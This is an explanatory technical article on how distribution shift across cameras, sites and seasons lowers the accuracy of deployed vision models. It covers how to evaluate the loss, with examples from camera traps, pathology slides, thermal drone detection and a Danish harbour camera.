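# Distribution shift in deployed vision models: loss of accuracy across cameras and over time

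## How a fixed vision model works and how its input can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of a machine-learning model's training data and those of the data it later processes. It is a common cause of lost accuracy in computer vision. A company or city usually trains a vision model once, connects it to many cameras and leaves it running for months or years. During that time, the light, the season, the objects in view and sometimes the cameras themselves change, and the model's error rate can rise.

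A domain is a set of images taken under the same conditions, such as one camera, one site or one season. The model is trained on images from the source domain and used on images from the target domain. Cross-camera shift is a difference between images from different cameras or sites. Drift is a shift over time in a single video stream.

### From video frame to output

The city of Bellevue, Washington, has released 101 hours of video from five traffic intersections, according to Microsoft's *Don't let data drift derail edge compute machine learning models*. In a group of cameras like this, each camera sends its frames to a trained neural network. A classifier assigns each image, or each object cropped from it, to a class such as "bus". A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A re-identification network gives each person or vehicle an identity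 by matching it across cameras.

The network often runs on a small server near the cameras, known as an edge server. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: street video contains personal data, which privacy law favours keeping on site, and one 4K security camera can produce up to 56 megabits of compressed video per second. An edge server typically has a few low-power graphics processors and only milliseconds to process each frame, so operators choose small networks.

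A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then freeze the weights, so the same image always gives the same output. If accuracy at a camera changes afterwards, either the images have changed, which includes any new compression or resizing before they reach the network, or the correct answers have changed.

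The network first turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and then computes its output from that embedding. The smallest version of DINOv3, which *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses for industrial inspection, has 21 million weights and produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each small patch. Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so a simple final layer can separate the classes.

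DINOv3 is a foundation model, which means its makers pretrained it on very large and varied data, about 1.7 billion images, so that others could reuse it for many tasks. Engineers often adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training from the existing weights on a smaller set of images from the task at hand. Fine-tuning normally needs labels, which take people a long time to write, so many systems use pseudo-labels, which a model produces and the training program treats as correct. When a large, accurate model labels images for a small one, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. When a model trains on its own pseudo-labels, an early mistake can affect the next round of training and grow. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this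 error accumulation.

### Why small specialised models are fragile

A small network can learn only a limited range of appearances, so one option is to give each camera its own model. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (2021) uses a large teacher model to label footage from one camera, then trains a small student model on the labeled footage. The student can then use all its weights for a single viewpoint, focal distance and range of light. Microsoft reports that specialization reduces the computing and memory needed for object detectors by a factor of 96.

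A student model trained for one camera may rely on cues that hold only at that camera. Suppose vehicles always appear in the lower half of the frame, at roughly the same size, on grey asphalt. Position, size and background then help to separate vehicles from people, and training rewards their use. If snow covers the road or something knocks the camera mount, some of these cues no longer hold, and a small network has few others to use. Microsoft reports that accuracy in the field drops by as much as 22% when the data drift. *EdgeMA* (2023), a system for adapting models on edge devices, is based on the premise that small networks have too little capacity to cover the variation in objects and so need regular updates.

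The specialised student is brittle because of the combination of little capacity and training on a narrow range of images. Small size alone does not make a model brittle. The 21-million-weight DINOv3 fits on the same kind of server, and its training included supervision by a model with 7 billion weights.

### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of image and label turns up. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference between this distribution in training and in use. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

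p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of images and p(y) is the distribution of classes. p(y | x) is the probability of a label given an image, and p(x | y) is the distribution of images within a given class. Each type of shift changes one factor and leaves the factor it is multiplied by unchanged.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a camera that switches to infrared at dusk produces grey, grainy frames, but the correct label for a person in them is still "person". Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving model trained in clear weather and then used in fog or snow. They separately list changes in the make-up of a class, such as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training but mostly trucks later. This also fits the broad sense of covariate shift, as long as the correct label of each picture stays the same.

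Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while the distribution of images within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, when a city closes a street to traffic for a market, people replace vehicles in the camera's view, but people and vehicles each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that assuming a constant p(x | y) suits recognition tasks because the object causes the image.

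Concept shift changes p(y | x), so the same image acquires a different correct label. The clearest camera examples come from anomaly detection, where a system flags unusual events. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which is normal on a bike path but an anomaly on a similar-looking pavement. The correct label depends on where the cyclist is riding rather than on the cyclist's appearance.

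*Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines how anomaly detectors meant for any scene perform when the rules are local. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, three methods that need no training had scored 0.80 to 0.85 on a collection of crime videos from many scenes. They scored 0.49 to 0.56 on footage of a single street, where the anomalies included jaywalking and illegal parking. Two methods that had first modelled normal activity in that street reached only 0.67. The comparison does not isolate concept shift, since jaywalking also looks different from burglary or arson, but it does show that a general notion of "abnormal" helps little at a site with its own rules.

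The type of shift limits which remedies can work. Unlabelled footage can help against covariate shift, such as fog or infrared, because it contains the new appearance. It also contains information about a new class mix. But if the rules at a site change and the images do not, unlabelled footage cannot show the change, so someone has to supply new labels or state the new rule.

Terminology varies across the literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift". Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y) over time, "virtual drift" for covariate shift, and "real drift" for a change in p(y | x).

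### When only the class mix changes

Label shift can move an accuracy figure a long way without any change in the model or in the look of the objects. Take a model that is right on 95% of people and 70% of vehicles. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, so each class counts in proportion to its frequency:

- with 80% people: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%
- with 20% people: 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 70% = 75%

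A short lemma by Lipton and colleagues proves that if p(x | y) stays constant, the rate at which a fixed model gives each output within each true class also stays constant. The 95% and 70% rates therefore hold at both mixes, and only their weights in the average change.

The model's outputs also become less reliable. Suppose the model must choose between the two classes, so it labels 30% of vehicles as people. At the first mix, it reports 82% people when the true share is 80%. At the second, it reports 43% when the true share is 20%, so an operator using it to count pedestrians could reasonably call it broken. Precision for "person", the share of "person" labels that are correct, falls from 93% to 44%.

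A change in the mix of people and vehicles can also change the best guess for an ambiguous image. For example, a certain kind of dark, blurred crop might be twice as common among vehicles as among people. If 80% of the objects in the scene are people, such a crop shows a person with probability two thirds. If only 20% are people, that probability falls to one ninth, and the best guess becomes "vehicle". A model trained on the first mix tends to label doubtful crops as people, which is no longer the best choice on the second. If a correction lowered accuracy on people by ten points and raised it on vehicles by ten, overall accuracy would rise from 75% to 81% at the new mix but fall from 90% to 84% at the old one.

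Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the individual classes, so it doesn't depend on the class mix. For the model above it is 82.5% at both mixes. Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely on real streams. In the four driving datasets that Ryu and colleagues used, cars make up 52% to 78% of the objects and people 12% to 35%, while bicycles, motorcycles, buses and trucks each stay below 10%. A program that labelled everything "car" would have an accuracy of 78% on the most car-heavy stream, but a balanced accuracy of 17% over the six classes.

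Detectors must find objects as well as name them, so they need a different score, and the standard one is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps a true box by more than a set threshold. If the system accepts boxes at a lower confidence, it finds more of the objects but also accepts more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class in a single number, and mAP is the mean over the classes. Common classes therefore do not dominate mAP, but the class mix still affects it. For example, when more vehicles appear, the detector has more chances to mistake a vehicle for a person, which lowers precision for "person".

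### Mixed shifts and the pace of change

The images from a real camera seldom change in only one way. Ecologists photograph wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, includes such photographs because the traps differ in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the frequency of each species. All of these can also change at a single trap. For *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), Jeon, Tian and colleagues collected images from 546 traps, each with at least six months of data. Over the months, plants grow, the weather changes and animals migrate, so the background and the mix of species change together, causing covariate shift and label shift at the same time.

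In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combined shifts aside because they considered them rarer than the pure types and, at the time, impossible to solve. They had some reason to call them impossible, since unlabelled target data cannot identify a change in p(x, y) without some assumption about how it changes. But the claim that combined shifts are rarer does not hold for outdoor cameras. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes the criticism that assuming pure covariate or pure label shift is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a broader assumption that covers both. For an operator, the pure types are most useful as a reminder to check whether the images look different, the class mix has changed or the rules have changed.

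Drift can also be sudden, as when a technician replaces a camera and the new sensor renders colours differently, or gradual, as when a hedge grows into the view or a lens collects dirt. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "gradual" only for a period when old and new conditions alternate, and calls slow change through intermediate states "incremental". Some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift. In recurring drift, earlier conditions return, as with day and night or the seasons.

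How quickly the input changes affects what an operator can do. An operator can compare the date of a sudden change with the maintenance log. A gradual change has no single date, and a check that only compares this week with last week may never find a difference large enough to report. When drift recurs, old images become useful again, because a model that has lost accuracy on winter images over the summer will receive such images again when winter returns. Maharana and colleagues stress the advantage of reusing what a system learned earlier under the same conditions.

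A van that blocks the lens for ten minutes is an outlier rather than drift, and Gama and colleagues see no need to adapt to outliers. Neighbouring frames show mostly the same objects, so a thousand frames of one queue at a red light are closer to one independent observation than to a thousand. Over such a short window, the class mix can appear to shift even when the traffic is the same as on any other day.

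### The order of work

The operator first measures the loss of accuracy, by class and by camera, on images not used in training. The next step is to find the cause, because some problems, such as a bent camera mount, can be fixed without a new model. Labels are scarce after launch, so monitoring has to rely largely on signals that don't need them, with occasional labelled samples as a check. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, the labels available and the computing power the site can spare. Before replacing the old model, the operator tests the updated one, by class and by camera, on footage recorded after its training period.

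## Measuring the loss on cameras the model has not seen

An operator who adds a camera to a network first needs to know how accurate the existing model will be on it. To estimate this, the evaluator excludes several cameras entirely from training, labels a sample of their images and tests the model on that sample. Holding out a random tenth of the frames from all cameras is easier, but it measures accuracy only on cameras the model was trained on.

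### Splitting by camera

A random split of the images leaks information from the training set into the test set. Camera traps usually take a short burst of pictures at each trigger, about one per second in the data used in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). If one frame of a bobcat is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a network that has memorised the first will get the second right.

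The network can also learn to predict the label from the background. If most of one camera's pictures contain coyotes, it can learn to output "coyote" whenever that camera's rocks and bushes appear. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports a strong correlation between certain cameras and certain labels in iWildCam, the camera-trap task in *WILDS*. Keeping each burst on one side of the split stops near-duplicates from appearing on both sides, but the test pictures will still have familiar backgrounds unless whole cameras are withheld from training.

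A dataset collected by someone else can still overlap with the training data, because public collections can share sources. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, excluded two public collections from a test of wildlife models because the training set had drawn on them. A search of the remaining images found 7,042 possible near-duplicates of training images, but Fergus compared the pixels, looked at the pictures and concluded that none were near-duplicates.

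Engineers also need separate cameras for choosing between versions of the model. If they pick the version with the best score on the test cameras, that score will overstate how well the model works on new cameras. *WILDS* sets aside validation cameras for this purpose, although *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam.

The results should include a score for each camera and identify the worst one, because a pooled average mostly reflects the cameras with the most images. In iWildCam, the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The worst camera's score is reliable only if that camera has enough labelled images. At a true accuracy of 80%, a sample of 20 independent images has a standard error of nine percentage points, so among many such cameras one will score far below 80% by chance. With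 hundreds of cameras, the tenth percentile of the camera scores is more stable than the minimum.

Testing a model on withheld cameras estimates how well it will work at new installations. Jeon and colleagues argue that the usual focus on unseen locations does not match what ecologists need, and their StreamTrap benchmark instead follows individual cameras over time.

### Telling a hard scene from a shift

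Suppose a model scores 92% on new days at its training cameras and 74% at a new camera. Distribution shift need not explain all 18 points, because the new camera may overlook a distant, badly lit road where any model would do poorly. To find out, the evaluator trains a reference model on labelled images from the new camera and scores both models on the same test images. If the reference model reaches 80%, the loss divides as follows:

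92 − 74 = (92 − 80) + (80 − 74)

The scene accounts for 12 points of the lost accuracy and the shift for 6. Better training data or adaptation might recover the 6 points, but recovering the other 12 would probably take a better view, better lighting or a more capable model.

*WILDS* illustrates the problem using a wheat-head detector trained on images of European fields and run on North American ones. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so a detector could score lower there even if it had trained on images from the same region. A model that had also trained on North American images scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the one trained only on European images, so the shift did matter in this case.

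A fair reference model needs about as much training data as the original, but a new camera seldom provides that much. *WILDS* avoids this problem by replacing some of the original training images with target images and testing on the remaining target images. The mixed model must fit both domains, so it may score lower than a model trained only on the target, which would make the estimated loss from the shift too small. Within the target camera, the training and test images should come from different days, or near-duplicates will appear in both sets.

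If there are many cameras and the withheld ones are chosen at random, they should be about as hard as the rest. *WILDS* relies on this for iWildCam and trains no reference model for that dataset, though it notes that cameras vary a lot and that the comparison would be worth making.

### Camera traps

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained on ten locations, kept one for validation and tested on the other nine. For comparison, they also tested on the ten training locations, using images from even dates for training and odd dates for testing. They alternated dates because a single cut-off date would have introduced seasonal differences in vegetation and wildlife between the training and test images.

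The classifier got 19.1% of images wrong at the training locations and 41.0% at the new ones. When it classified only a crop of each animal, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping removes most of the background and nearly halves the gap in percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubles at the new locations, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. A difference in species mix probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets.

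More images from the same ten locations would not have solved the problem, since quadrupling the number per location raised accuracy on crops from new locations by less than three points. Beery and colleagues estimate that the classifier needed 10,000 examples of a class to reach the same error rate at new locations as it reached with 500 at known ones. This factor of 20 is only a rough guide because the trend lines behind it fit the data loosely.

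Moving to new locations reduced accuracy less for detecting animals than for identifying them. The detector's mean average precision fell from about 77 (out of 100) at known locations to 71 at new ones. When the researchers kept only the most confident detection in each burst, it was about 85 at both. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the images, pairing them with photographs from the Serengeti to test models across continents.

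The iWildCam task is larger, with 243 training cameras in several countries, 48 test cameras and 182 classes. Its main score is macro F1, which, like balanced accuracy, is an average over classes. The F1 score of each class combines precision with recall, the share of the class's images that the model finds. In the original *WILDS* experiments of 2020, macro F1 was 47.0 on new days at the training cameras and 31.0 at new cameras. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that the model lost most on the rarer species.

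Which cameras appear harder can depend on whether an evaluator reports accuracy or macro F1. Accuracy was lower (62.7%) but macro F1 was higher (37.4) on the 32 validation cameras than on the test cameras. The two groups contain different species and different shares of empty pictures.

Scores at new cameras have since improved, but a gap remains. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a foundation model trained to match images with captions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a macro F1 of 47.2 at known cameras and 35.6 at new ones. Their method, which penalises the model for adding visual features it did not use before fine-tuning, gave 49.6 and 38.1, the best new-camera score in their comparison. The gap was 16 points in 2020 and is between 11 and 12 here, with or without the new method. They tested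 only one fairly small version of CLIP on this task, so larger models may do better.

In a test from November 2026, Fergus compared four openly available systems at sites in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that had contributed no training data to the main system, DeepFaune-SSA. DeepFaune-SSA, which uses one network to find the animal and another, built on DINOv3, to name it, named the right species in 90.1% of images. Two YOLO detectors, which find and name animals in a single pass, reached 55.6% and 54.7%. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels from around the world, reached 53.0%.

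General training data could explain much of the difference between the YOLO detectors and DeepFaune-SSA. Both had trained on the same regional images, but the network that finds animals for DeepFaune-SSA had trained on millions of images from many projects, and DINOv3 on far more. Fergus's conclusion that the comparison isolates the architecture is therefore too strong. The YOLO detectors found no animal in about a quarter of the images, against 1.6% for DeepFaune-SSA.

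Most of SpeciesNet's errors, by contrast, were correct but coarser labels, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, which it gave in 31.7% of images. Fergus counted these as errors because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. Someone who only wanted to sort animals into broad groups could count them as correct, which would raise the score to about 85%.

### People across camera networks

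Person re-identification needs a different split because each class is an individual person, and everyone at a new site is new to the model. The evaluator therefore withholds people as well as cameras from training. In a cross-dataset test, the model trains on one camera network, such as a campus's, and then matches people across another network's cameras without further training.

To re-identify the person in a query image, the program ranks a gallery of other images by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked image shows the same person. Researchers also report mAP, but they average it over queries rather than object classes, so it is not comparable with a detector's mAP.

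The gallery must leave out pictures of the query person from the query camera. Otherwise the model can score well by matching the backgrounds of neighbouring frames, without ever matching a person across cameras. Reporting results for each pair of cameras also makes sense, since a model may match people well between two street cameras and badly between a street camera and a dim corridor. Ten cameras form 45 pairs, so some pairs will have few people in common and their scores will be uncertain. A reference model for the new network has to train on people who do not appear in the test.

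### Hospitals and slide scanners

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with dyes, and a scanner turns each slide into a digital image. In the Camelyon17 task of *WILDS*, a model classifies small patches of these images by whether they contain tumour tissue. The data come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the validation data and the fifth supplies the test data.

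Average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The benchmark uses the fifth hospital as its test because its patches looked the most distinctive, so 70.3% is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

The 23-point gap between the training hospitals and the fifth also includes the effects of both shift and leakage. The new patches from the training hospitals came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches can share up to two thirds of their pixels. A reference model trained after moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set gives a cleaner comparison. Its accuracy on the other nine slides was 82.9%, up from 71.0%. About 12 points of the loss therefore seem to come from the shift, and probably more, since one slide is very little training data.

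Results at the fifth hospital also varied widely between training runs. Ten runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with 95% accuracy at the known hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. An evaluator should test the exact weights that will be deployed, because another run of the same training program may behave differently.

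These early scores are well out of date. *WILDS* cites work that closed the gap on a similar dataset by varying the stain colours during training. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, is a second-hand source, but it lists a top score of 95.4% at the fifth hospital, dated July 2024.

Camelyon17 cannot show how much accuracy a model loses when only the scanner changes, because the hospitals also differ in their patients and staining. *WILDS* describes staining as the main difference. To measure the effect of the scanner alone, a laboratory would have to scan the same slides on two machines.

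### Thermal drone detection

Airports and other sensitive sites can use thermal cameras to spot drones at night. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained the same detector separately on several public datasets and tested each version on all of them. The H2 dataset comes from two cameras at a harbour and a university campus. CST has the most images and covers many kinds of background. LRDDv3 was filmed from a flying drone and shows heat in artificial colours, while the other two are greyscale. The table gives mAP out of 100. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.25, which is a lenient threshold.

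| Training data | Tested on CST | Tested on H2 | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 74.7 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
| H2 | 29.1 | 68.5 | 0.2 |
| LRDDv3 | 42.6 | 74.6 | 41.8 |

The CST detector scores 74.7 on its own test set but only 1.0 on LRDDv3. A detector trained on LRDDv3 reaches only 41.8 there, so roughly 33 of the 74 lost points reflect a harder or more poorly labelled dataset, and the other 41 reflect the shift. Transfer in the opposite direction works much better. The artificial colours may partly explain this, although the datasets also differ in viewpoint and scenery.

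On H2, the best detectors trained on CST and LRDDv3 both beat the reference model, the best detector trained on H2. H2's training images come from the harbour and its test images from the campus, so the reference model was also tested at a site it had not seen. A reference model with narrow training data therefore does not set an upper limit on performance.

The order changes under stricter overlap thresholds, where the H2 detector leads. One reason is that the boxes in some datasets fit tightly around the drone's body, while those in others also include the arms and propellers. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across domains, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) count such labelling differences among the causes of shift and note that formal definitions often overlook them. An evaluator should look at a few dozen boxes from each dataset before attributing a low score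 to the camera.

Lenhard and colleagues conclude that training data mattered more than architecture. On the CST test set, mAP ranged from 13.1 to 74.7 depending on the training data, but only from 64.8 to 75.9 across seven models trained on CST. The conclusion is sound for someone choosing between these options, but the comparison is uneven because the seven models all belong to two generations of the YOLO family, while the range for training data includes CST's own training set. The experiment does not show that switching to a very different or much larger pretrained model would make as little difference.

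Even on CST's own test set, the configuration with the lowest miss rate missed 41.9% of the drones, and 36.7% of its detections were false alarms. The configuration with the highest mAP missed 47.1%. A detector tested on another dataset missed at least 60% of the drones.

These miss rates are for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25, whereas mAP summarises performance over all thresholds. On images from one of the two H2 cameras, the CST detector had an mAP of 54.3 but missed 93.4% of the drones. It evidently scored many real drones higher than the background but still below 0.25. Lowering the threshold for that camera might recover some of them but also cause more false alarms.

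Deshmukh and colleagues warn that mAP can hide a failure in one part of a detector behind an improvement in another. They recommend measuring separately how many objects the detector proposes at all, how often it names an object correctly when given the true box, how accurately it places its boxes, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

The two H2 cameras recorded the same flights. On the FLIR camera, a detector trained on InfraTec images scored 61.4, close to the 62.5 of the detector trained on FLIR images. On the InfraTec camera, the FLIR-trained detector scored only 45.9, compared with 69.0 for the InfraTec-trained one. The cameras also had different viewpoints, so isolating the effect of the sensor would require a more controlled experiment. The difference is still a reason for an operator with two types of camera to test transfer in both directions.

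### How much information the test frames carry

Because frames from one camera are so alike, the model's errors on them tend to go together. Suppose there are k cameras with m frames each. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and r the correlation between two results from the same camera. The sum of one camera's results has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². If the cameras are independent of one another, the variance of the overall accuracy is:

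σ² / (km) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. With 10 cameras, 1,000 frames each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The 10,000 frames therefore give as much information about average accuracy as about 99 independent frames (10,000 / 100.9).

If the measured accuracy is 80%, treating the frames as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. The correct margin is about 8 points, and slightly more after adjusting for having only ten cameras. At this accuracy, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the cameras' individual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 points.

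Labelling more frames from the same cameras barely helps. Doubling the frames per camera from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the effective number from 99.1 to 99.6, and it can never exceed k/r, which is 100 here. With 100 frames per camera, a tenth of the original labelling work, it is still 92. Labelling 10,000 frames spread over 20 cameras would raise it to 196.

Nobody knows r in advance, and frames from the same minute are more alike than frames from different weeks. A bootstrap over cameras avoids having to estimate r. The program draws cameras at random with replacement until it has as many as in the original test, computes the score on all their frames, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. To compare two models, the program uses the same draws for both and computes the difference between their scores.

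Fergus calculated intervals by resampling cameras. SpeciesNet's accuracy in Malawi was 34.2%, with an interval from 30.3% to 38.1%, about four times as wide as it would be if the images were independent. That corresponds to a design effect of about 16, so the 9,056 images estimate accuracy less precisely than 600 independent images would. The Namibian dataset did not identify its cameras, so Fergus resampled bursts of images instead. This accounts for near-duplicate frames but not for differences between cameras, so the Namibian intervals are probably too narrow.

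## Measuring the loss at one camera as months pass

Once a camera has been running for a while, the model's training data includes footage from it, and the operator mainly needs to know how accurate the model will be next month. The evaluator therefore splits the footage by date.

### The next-interval test

In a next-interval test, the evaluator divides the labelled footage into consecutive periods, such as months, trains a model on all footage up to a cut-off at the end of one period, and scores it on the next. The evaluator then moves the cut-off forward one period and repeats the test, so T periods of footage give T − 1 scores. If labelling, training and approving a model takes three weeks in practice, the test should leave a three-week gap between the cut-off and the footage used for scoring, because the operator could not have had the model in service any sooner.

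A random split of the frames inflates the score, partly because near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the frames go to training, 96% of the test frames have at least one adjacent frame in the training set (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). Shuffling also hides the effect of new conditions. If snow fell on a single day in January, most frames of that snow are in the training set, whereas a model in service that day would have been trained without them.

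To separate these two effects, the evaluator can also withhold whole days from the training months. Suppose a model scores 94% on shuffled frames, 89% on withheld days and 81% on the following month. The first drop, of 5 points, comes mainly from losing the near-duplicates. The other 8 points are lost because of the change of month, which may have brought unfamiliar images, harder ones or both. A reference model trained on other days of the new month shows how many of those 8 points newer training data could recover.

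Each score in a next-interval test comes from a freshly trained model, so the test measures how well regular retraining would work. To measure what happens without retraining, the evaluator freezes one model and scores it on every later month. Comparing the frozen and fresh models on the same month's images shows how much accuracy is lost without updating, largely independent of how difficult that month is. For a fair comparison, both models should train on the same amount of data.

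### Separating ageing from the seasons

A frozen model's score can fall because the site is changing for good or because winter has turned into summer. Only a permanent change makes the model age. A simple formula for the score in month m of year y is:

score(m, y) = b + s(m) − a × (years since training) + noise

Here b is a baseline, s(m) is the seasonal effect of that month and a is the loss per year from ageing. Subtracting the score for the same month a year later removes both b and s(m):

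score(m, y) − score(m, y + 1) = a + noise

Suppose a model scores 80% in March and 65% in August, then 78% the next March and 63% the next August. Comparing the same month in each year gives a loss from ageing of 2 points a year. Extrapolating from the 15-point drop over the five months from the first March to August would give a loss of 36 points a year.

Twelve monthly scores cover one seasonal cycle, and the thirteenth allows the first comparison of the same month in two years. A single comparison is weak evidence, because one March may be much snowier than the next. If each monthly score has a margin of error of 3 points, the difference between two has a margin of about 4.2 (3 × √2), which is too wide to detect a loss of 2 points. Two full years give twelve differences, and their average has a margin of about 1.2 points if the errors are independent.

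The formula assumes that ageing is steady and that the seasonal cycle repeats, but repaving a road lowers the score in one step, on a date the operator can look up. The size of the seasonal effect also depends on the training data. It is likely to be larger for a model trained only on images from February, which has never seen summer, than for one trained on images from a whole year.

### A thermal camera at a Danish harbour

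Much of the public evidence on drift at a fixed camera comes from a thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) released 298 hours of its video as the Long-term Thermal Drift (LTD) dataset. The dataset has a two-minute clip for every half hour, with weather records, and covers the calendar months from January to August. The video was recorded in two stretches, from May to September 2020 and from January 2021 into the spring.

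The researchers trained two person detectors on 100 frames from February, the coldest month, and tested them on 100 frames each from January, April and August. The scores are mAP out of 100, with a required overlap of 0.5 between predicted and true boxes. YOLOv5 scored 79.3 in January, 48.6 in April and 48.3 in August. Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, scored 64.0, 25.6 and 31.8. There was no test on other days in February, so the January scores are the closest thing to a same-season baseline.

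Nikolov and colleagues also tested autoencoders, which compress an image, then rebuild it. The rebuilding error usually rises on images unlike the training images. For a simple autoencoder trained on February images, the error was 0.0042 in January, 0.0109 in April and 0.0147 in August. An anomaly detector that predicts the next frame from the previous four showed no such rise. The researchers suggest that its connections between early and late layers let it reproduce the background in any season.

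They conclude that training frames from a whole month gave better and more stable models than frames from a single day. This holds for the simple autoencoder but not for the object detectors. YOLOv5 scored 53.9 in April when its 100 training frames came from one day, 5.3 points more than when they came from all of February. The difference may be noise because there were so few test frames, but it does not support the claim.

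In a further experiment, the researchers used the autoencoder's error, the temperature, the humidity and the time of day to find when the images had begun to look unusual, which gave a date of 5 March. Adding 100 frames from the following week to the training set raised YOLOv5's score from 48.6 to 66.4 in April and from 48.3 to 61.1 in August. It also raised the January score from 79.3 to 86.9, although January already resembled the February training data, so some of the benefit probably came from doubling the training set. A control model trained with 100 more February frames would have measured the effect of the larger training set.

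### The detection challenges of 2022 and 2026

For a competition in 2022, the organisers labelled people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in far more of the footage. Competitors trained on one day, one week or one month of February footage and submitted detections for eight other months. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

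The competition paper dates the training day to February 2020, but its footage runs from 14 May 2020 to 30 April 2021, so the only February it covers is in 2021. The table lists the test months in the order the camera recorded them. Scores are mAP out of 100, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes them much lower than the 2021 scores. The baseline is a standard YOLOv5.

| Test month | Baseline, trained on one day | Baseline, trained on one month | Winner, trained on one month |
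|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 30.3 |
| June 2020 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 29.3 |
| July 2020 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
| August 2020 | 8.4 | 19.4 | 31.1 |
| September 2020 | 4.4 | 18.3 | 47.8 |
| January 2021 | 15.5 | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| March 2021 | 14.3 | 28.5 | 37.3 |
| April 2021 | 11.5 | 20.4 | 34.1 |

Six of the eight test months came before the training month. The low summer scores cannot be the result of ageing, because the summer footage is older than the training footage. They reflect the differences between February and summer, and any differences in how hard each month's footage is. No calendar month appears in two different years, so the footage cannot show whether a change is permanent or seasonal.

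September was the winner's best month but one of the baseline's weaker ones, so drift in a given month doesn't affect every model equally. The class mix may explain part of this difference. Motorcycles make up only 0.5% of the labelled boxes but count for a quarter of a four-class mAP, so a few motorcycles can change a monthly score considerably. Per-class scores would help test this explanation.

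The winning team started from pretrained detectors, merged the weights of several trained versions and used neighbouring frames to strengthen uncertain detections. Its model trained on a month of footage still lost more than a third of its January score by July. More varied training data helped up to a point. The baseline's weighted score, which counts months further from February more heavily, rose from 8.7 with one day of training footage to 15.9 with a week and 19.6 with a month. The runner-up used only a week of footage even when a month was available, because more brought no improvement.

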